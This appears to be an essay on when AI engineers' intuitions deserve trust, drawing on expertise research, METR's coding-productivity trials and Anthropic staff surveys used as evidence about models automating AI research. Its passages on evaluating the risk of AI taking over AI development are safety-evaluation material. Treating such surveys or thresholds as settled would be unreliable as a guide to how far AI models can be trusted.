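In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on which professions develop expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists, because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Shanteau also found that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same, which puts people who judge AI models at a disadvantage because the models keep changing.

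Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives his example of a meteorologist, who learns in a kind environment because she has plenty of information and soon finds out what the weather did. His example of a wicked environment is a doctor in the early 20th century who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them, and every new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

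In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) recommends to fellow engineers a later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues. The paper distinguishes the setting where people learn something from the setting where they use it. Experience is a good guide only if the two match closely. An engineer could therefore learn one generation of AI models thoroughly, from excellent feedback, and still misjudge the next.

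### Four judgments by the same engineer

The table applies these conditions to four judgments that an engineer at an AI company might make. The last column is a rough guess, since jobs differ a lot. The "thousands" estimate is based on someone who checks 20 outputs a day for 250 days a year, which is 5,000 outputs.

| Judgment | Feedback | Delay | Corrections in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| This output is wrong | Running the code or checking a source | Seconds to days | Thousands |
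| This training run will fail | Training metrics, then tests of the finished model | Hours to months | Dozens |
| The next model will manage this task | Trying the task on the new model | Months | A few releases |
| AI will cause a catastrophe | None before the event | Unknown | None |

*Kind and Wicked* (2024), a programmer's blog post, calls computer science a kind environment because compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer, flag errors immediately. This is true of the errors a compiler can detect, but a program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong tax.

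Someone who checks only the outputs that look suspicious can overestimate how good her intuition is. Suppose an engineer reads 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. She suspects 60, checks them, and finds that 54 are wrong, so her hunches seem to be right 90% of the time. But she has missed 46 of the 100 errors, and will hear about them only if someone else complains. She could discover this by checking a random sample of 100 outputs she had accepted, which should turn up about five errors. If she does this regularly for a few years, her sense that an output is wrong will deserve a lot of trust.

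When an engineer predicts that a training run will fail, she may find out within hours that she was right, because the model's error score shoots up. Other failures appear only when someone tests the finished model. If she stops every run that looks bad to her, nobody learns which ones would have recovered, and she will seem to have been right every time. She can let small runs finish to test her judgment, but a large run may not behave like a small one.

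Even if a practitioner has learned real cues, a simple formula might use them better than she does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 and the humans in eight, with no difference in the rest. One reason is that people judge the same case differently on different days. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from a personality test. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's rules consistently. An engineer with a good feel for training runs could try modeling her own judgments in the same way.

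**The next model will manage this task.** Feedback on this prediction is clear if the engineer writes down the task and the standard for success in advance, but it takes months to arrive. Making predictions about 50 tasks for each release wouldn't give her 50 separate lessons, because if the model were unexpectedly strong, she would be wrong about many of them at once.

With so few releases, it is also hard to tell skill from luck. If 1,000 engineers tossed coins to predict whether each of five new models would pass some test, about 31 would be right every time. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance tend to become overconfident. The cues can also become unreliable, as they did when a change of method ended the slow progress on the first ARC puzzles. An experienced engineer may well have some skill at prediction, at least for familiar tasks and for a model built much like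 the last one, but measuring that skill would take a written record of predictions.

An engineer judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe has never seen one, so she has had no chance to learn which signs come before it. Another year without one won't correct her either, because it is equally consistent with the danger being imaginary and with a catastrophe in 2040.

A successful warning can also remove the evidence that it was right, because it prevents what it predicts. If a practitioner persuades her company not to release a dangerous model and nothing happens, she may look like an alarmist. The typhoid doctor had the opposite problem, since his mistake made his predictions come true. Her only quick feedback comes from colleagues, who may call her sensible or ridiculous but don't know the answer any more than she does.

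Of the tasks Kahneman and Klein discuss, long-term political forecasting is the closest to predicting an AI catastrophe. Philip Tetlock studied experts' political forecasts for many years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical events are too complex. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. An AI catastrophe might be more predictable, for instance if it depended mostly on a technical fact about how models learn, but nobody has shown that it is.

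An engineer can have excellent intuition about an AI system's outputs without having any tested intuition about catastrophe. Nathan Labenz, for example, could check GPT-4's advice against advice he had already paid for, but he had no such check for his warning about the next generation of models.

Engineers can't tell which of their intuitions are expert knowledge by how they feel. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence depends largely on how well their information fits together, so a lot of weak but consistent evidence can make them too sure. Klein found that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence, which he and Kahneman connect with clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. AI engineers have both in their daily work. But a journalist's question about whether AI will kill everyone sounds like a question about their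 own subject, which may be why so many of them answer it.

### What might a practitioner know but be unable to say?

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. According to Chicago Reference's description of his book on the subject, relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and a cyclist in heavy traffic needs it to guess what a driver will do.

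Suppose an engineer maintains a customer-service model that invents refund policies. He fixes this, and the model starts inventing delivery dates. After a dozen such rounds, he feels that no patch will fix the underlying flaw. Another model makes mistakes just as often, but he feels that its flaw can be patched. He may be right about both models and still be unable to explain the difference.

Most of what he knows about these flaws is probably relational. An interviewer who asked about particular cases, as the researchers did with the nurses, might discover that he notices how quickly an error comes back in a new form. Some of his knowledge may be collective, such as his sense of which answers a customer would find odd. Little of it is somatic, because debugging takes little bodily skill. If that is right, "I can't explain it" often means that nobody has helped him explain it. In that case,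 a company that wanted to know how deep its models' flaws went could start by interviewing its engineers.

Tacit knowledge can be very important in engineering. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded using only published papers. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) similarly argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

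In these cases, outsiders have evidence that the knowledge exists, because some people can build a working laser and others with the same papers can't. Someone who only says "I know, but I can't tell you how" hasn't given such evidence, since a prejudice can be just as hard to put into words as a skill. *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins's account makes it hard to explain why what people leave unstated counts as knowledge.

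Kahneman and Klein say that skilled people often don't know which cues guide them, and that unskilled people are even less likely to know where their judgments come from. Suppose that 60% of skilled judges and 80% of unskilled ones can't explain their judgments. If a listener initially gives an engineer a 50% chance of being skilled, learning that the engineer can't explain his hunch should lower that chance to about 43%. This drop is too small to justify dismissing him, but it gives no reason to trust him more.

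The engineer's sense of how deep a flaw goes can be tested in a way that his feeling about human extinction can't. He and a colleague who has only read the bug reports could each predict which of ten flaws will return after the next round of fixes. If he does clearly better, he knows something that isn't in the reports.

### The certainty trough

Experience can affect people's confidence as well as their accuracy. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) thinks it is too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know little about it to fear it.

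MacKenzie studied the guidance of American nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgment went into them. For example, they had to use test flights over the Pacific to infer how a missile would perform on its way to the Soviet Union. People who supported the missiles and relied on the figures, but had no part in producing them, had fewer doubts. Opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons had the most. On a graph with the closest people on the left and the most hostile on the right, uncertainty dips in the middle, a dip MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

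Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, suggest why people just outside the inner circle of specialists are less uncertain than those inside it. Specialists in a dispute keep hearing their rivals' objections. Everyone else gets a condensed version of the dispute from colleagues, journals or the news, which tends to leave out the doubts. Decision-makers also have little use for small doubts, because they must either fund a project or not.

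The trough fits some claims about what AI can do, where the people who made the measurements were more careful than those who passed them on. METR published GPT-4's time horizon with a wide margin of error. ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, while many news outlets reported only the higher of Astra's two scores.

Product engineers are harder to place in the trough. They rely on other people's claims about what a model can do, as the officers relied on the missile figures, but they also produce knowledge about how often the model fails in their own product. Engineers at the bottom of the trough would have few doubts about AI tools, yet the share of developers who trust the tools fell in Stack Overflow's survey. An executive who has staked a company on AI and never debugs it is more likely to be at the bottom, though this is a guess. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues can't test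 either placement because it didn't measure how certain respondents were.

Outsiders don't fit MacKenzie's pattern well either. In his case, the people furthest from the missiles doubted that they would work as promised. Among outsiders who distrust AI companies, some think the companies exaggerate what their models can do, while others think the models will soon be too powerful to control.

A seminar blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects more generally that the graph's horizontal axis mixes people's closeness to the technology with their politics. Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, supported bombers, and his doubts may have come more from that than from his distance from the tests. Similarly, someone who wants to ban AI and someone who has never thought about it are both far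 from the laboratory, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally certain about the technology.

It can also be hard to distinguish producers from users. Myanna Lahsen found this when she studied the scientists who build and use computer models of the climate. She also found that the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their own models' shortcomings, so the people closest to a technology aren't always the best judges of it. The roles overlap even more at AI companies, where the people who train a model often use it to write code.

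But the analogy is weakest when the subject is catastrophe. People who doubt a missile's accuracy have less faith in the weapon, whereas people who are unsure about AI may be more or less worried about it. One researcher may be afraid because she can't predict what the next model will do, while another who is just as unsure may conclude that there is nothing definite to fear. A person can also be completely certain that AI will kill everyone. At best, the trough predicts how sure people will be, not how worried they will be.

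The missile experts were also close to actual measurements. Nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, so there are no insiders who know how the figure was produced. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Andrew Ng's one in 10 million are both personal estimates.

### Does anyone pass the test?

Practitioners can fairly reply that Kahneman and Klein's conditions disqualify everybody. No philosopher or professional forecaster has had feedback on human extinction. Statistical formulas don't help, because they need similar past cases. If we ignore engineers because they have never seen an AI catastrophe, it seems unfair to listen to theorists who have never seen one either and have never trained a model.

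I think this defence is right about intuition, but it undermines everyone else's intuitions without giving us a reason to trust practitioners'. If nobody has a tested feeling for the risk, neither an engineer's calm nor a philosopher's dread is evidence.

The conditions also apply only to intuitions, meaning judgments that arrive without visible reasoning. Anyone can examine an argument step by step, whatever its author's experience. Readers can assess Yoshua Bengio's argument about rogue AI, or an engineer's argument about why a chain of events would break down, without trusting either person's instincts. But estimating how likely each step is still takes intuition, and in the earlier seven-step example the answer depended almost entirely on those estimates. Theorists get no better feedback on these estimates than engineers do.

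Practitioners get feedback on some of the steps in an argument about catastrophic risk. An engineer who tests whether agents stay within their permissions may have seen thousands of attempts, and on that question her intuition deserves more trust than a theorist's. Collins and Evans argue that experience can make someone an expert without formal qualifications, but that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. By that standard, she is an expert on whether agents stay within their permissions but has no special authority on whether governments would react in time.

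Forecasters have a different advantage. Those who answer many questions that resolve within a year or so learn whether the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. What they learn about using probabilities may not carry over to an event that has never happened. Even weather forecasters, who get some of the best feedback of any profession, predict temperature and rain better than hail.

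## How accurate are hands-on impressions when they can be checked?

Practitioners' judgments of catastrophic risk can't be checked for accuracy, but some of their other judgments about AI can, such as how much time a tool saves or how soon a model will pass a test. Their record on these helps show which kinds of impressions can be wrong even after weeks of using a system.

### A trial of AI coding tools

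*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's early-2025 test of whether AI made experienced programmers faster. METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

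Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and logged their time on 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average.

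Because the developers described each task before the coin toss, AI could not influence which tasks went into each group. The researchers estimated:

change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

They also adjusted for difficulty, since the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The table applies the results to a task that takes one hour without AI:

| Source | Minutes with AI |
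|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 37 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | 46 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 48 |
| Measured | 71 |

The developers finished the study believing that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the low end is far from a 20% saving. The measured figure came from the developers' own time logs, so their overall impression contradicted their own records of individual tasks.

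Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about how much difference AI made.

This is probably because people doing ordinary work learn how long tasks take but almost never see the same task done both with and without AI. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. If times typically vary by a factor of two from one task to the next, chance alone would make one group of eight tasks take at least 40% longer than the other about one time in three, so no single developer could have noticed a 19% slowdown. The effect became visible only when the researchers pooled everyone's tasks.

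Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, which may also have made it feel shorter. When using AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output or doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and doing it himself.

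Using the tools hardly corrected the developers' error. Their average estimate moved from 24% to 20%, closing 4 points of the 43-point gap between their forecast and the measurement.

Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down most programmers. The developers in the trial knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown appeared to be larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The models also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay because long-time users relied on them. The same tools might have saved a lot of time on a new or unfamiliar project.

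### What has changed since

The 19% slowdown is not a reliable measure of how current AI coding tools affect developers' speed. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the original developers, the estimated time saving from AI was 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. For the new developers it was 4%, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than these estimates.

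The study ran into trouble because developers didn't want to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

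An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would help with. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving will be only about 7%.

The first trial also had some of this problem. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back large, open-ended tasks and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

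The 18% saving in the second experiment is close to the 20% that developers in the first wrongly believed they had saved. If both figures are right, their impression became accurate because the tools improved, although nobody had corrected it. The second experiment can't settle how accurate developers' impressions are now, because it is missing many of the people with the highest opinion of AI.

### Faster at what?

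Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked them separately how AI affected the speed and value of their work. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day works much faster, but adds little value if the project hardly needed a chart. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

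METR examined the seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more when asked about gains in value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit its own sense of what AI agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had said too little for METR to judge. The most extreme claims therefore mostly failed the check, but METR chose these seven for their high answers, so they may not resemble the other respondents.

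The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. If AI multiplies the value of someone's work by 1.4, losing it would reduce that value by 29%, so the two answers agree surprisingly well. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay, some people offered more than their whole salary, and an AI model estimated the salaries.

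METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that the staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth, though they may have adjusted too far or may do work that AI helps with less. If METR is right, reading about other people's errors improved its staff's estimates more than weeks of using the tools had improved those of the developers in the trial.

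A developer can also be right that AI helps her write code faster but wrong to infer that her company is finishing more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers produced 30% more code, but the amount of completed software did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The average time to review a change rose from about 7 days to 10.5, and reviewers commented more on each change.

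It isn't clear whether people lower their estimates as they gain experience. Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, surveyed more than 1,500 people who work in software. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least 10 hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. But METR's respondents thought AI's effect on the value of their work had grown from 1.3 times to 2 times over about the same period. A different mix of people may have answered Atlassian's survey each year, and METR's respondents relied on memory for the earlier figure.

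### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Anthropic has used such impressions to help judge whether its models are dangerous. One danger it watches for, which Evan Hubinger described, is AI taking over the work of improving AI.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a survey of staff who had used early versions of the model. Some had spent more than two hours testing it on their own research tasks. Anthropic asked seven researchers whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none thought it could. One estimated that it roughly doubled their productivity.

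Seven people is a very small sample. Even if a quarter of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, there would have been a 13% chance that seven chosen at random would all say no.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published a staff survey alongside the results of research tests, such as training a language model and writing a compiler. The model scored close to the maximum, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. In the survey, the median heavy user reported doubled productivity. The mean was more than threefold, which suggests a few people gave very high answers. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not do a junior researcher's job.

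METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that by the time of Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic had come to rely mostly on the survey, which 16 staff members answered, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic argued that a model that could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher posed very little risk of automating research and development.

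METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. If ten researchers each work twice as fast, they do the work of twenty, even if the model couldn't replace any one of them.

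Relying on the majority's view may also be a mistake, because the people who disagree with it might be the ones who have learned to use the model best. If the majority decides, as it apparently did for Opus 4.5, four out of 16 staff members could say that a model was ready to replace a junior researcher without affecting the result.

But the staff could judge parts of research that the tests didn't cover. Test problems are self-contained and have clear answers, while a research job involves deciding what to work on and noticing when a result looks wrong. A researcher who has watched a model lose track of a long project has seen a weakness that a near-perfect test score doesn't show. Evidence from other companies supports this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts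 based on benchmarks imply.

The staff's "no" therefore probably deserves more trust than their productivity estimates. They could base the "no" on parts of the job they had seen the model fail at, but to estimate productivity they had to imagine their work without AI, a comparison that the developers in METR's trial got wrong. However, Anthropic's staff had an interest in saying "no", because a "yes" could have brought stricter safeguards and delayed the release.

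### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic later polled more people, and 130 answered its Slack poll for the Claude Mythos system card, according to METR. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that by October 2026, staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

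METR compared these claims with the company's actual progress. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including unreleased models' test scores, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

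The two figures are less contradictory than they look. If AI speeds up only part of the work, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI made 55% of Anthropic's work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the company would move about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, it would move only 2.2 times as fast. The other 45% might include time spent waiting for training runs to finish.

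This arithmetic can't fully justify the staff's estimate, since they were describing their work as a whole, including the slow parts that depended on them, so they probably exaggerated somewhat. The figures also cover different periods, because the poll was about one new model in October while METR's estimate covers a whole year.

The measured figure is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic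 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

When staff overstate their productivity, a model looks closer to automating research than it is, so this error should make a company more cautious. Anthropic was still not cautious enough for METR. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

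### Do people who build AI forecast it better?

Before the results of METR's first trial were known, 54 machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies, and 34 economists forecast the outcome. Both groups had a detailed description of the study and could earn more money for better forecasts. The machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 38% and the economists 39%, so knowing how AI works gave the experts no real advantage. The developers came closer with their forecast of 24%, perhaps because they knew the projects.

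All three groups had good reason to expect AI to save time. Earlier experiments had found that it helped a lot with simpler programming tasks, and in one, programmers using AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster. Since all the forecasts concerned a single result, comparing them can't show which group is better at forecasting in general.

People's forecasts of how quickly AI will improve are often too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict AI's score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The forecast and the result may not refer to the same set of problems, so the size of the error is uncertain.

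People who study AI progress full-time have also underestimated it. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Within weeks, Anthropic raised its published estimate from "at least 1.5" to 1.7. METR's estimate was higher still, at 1.9, partly because it included unreleased models. An outsider who knew only the public models would have had good reason to see less acceleration.

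These misses come from thezvi, a blogger who thinks people should have been alarmed sooner. Naam has collected misses in the opposite direction. Both discuss AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. According to thezvi, METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario greatly overestimates how long a research task AI can complete in practice, and at OpenAI that length grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. The same forecast can look too slow when judged by test scores and too fast when judged by everyday research, so it matters which measure the forecaster named in advance.

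### Which way do impressions err?

The errors depend on what people were judging:

| Judgment | How people did | Did experience correct them? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of my tasks will take longest? | Fairly well | Probably, since they finish tasks every day |
| How much time does AI save me? | Much too high in early 2025, unclear now | Hardly at all during the trial |
| How much more do I achieve with AI? | Probably too high at the extremes | Unclear, since surveys disagree |
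| Can this model do a colleague's whole job? | Not clearly wrong | Partly, by watching it try |
| What will future models score on tests? | Often too low | Sometimes, but only after the models arrived |

People overestimated AI mostly when they had to imagine doing their current work without it, while most of their underestimates were about models that did not yet exist. Among early users of GPT-4, Bubeck overrated the model's programming ability, and Gates had underestimated the pace of progress, expecting to wait two or three years for an exam result that he saw within months.

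The two errors don't cancel out. An engineer who learns about METR's first trial might decide to trust all her favourable impressions of AI less. That could improve her estimate of how much time AI saves her, but her forecasts might get worse if she also expected less from the next model.

She could try to correct her impressions by running METR's experiment on herself, tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI and logging her time. If her task times vary by a factor of two, as in the earlier example, she would need about 500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown. At two hours each, those tasks would take about six months of full-time work, and by then she would probably be using a different model.
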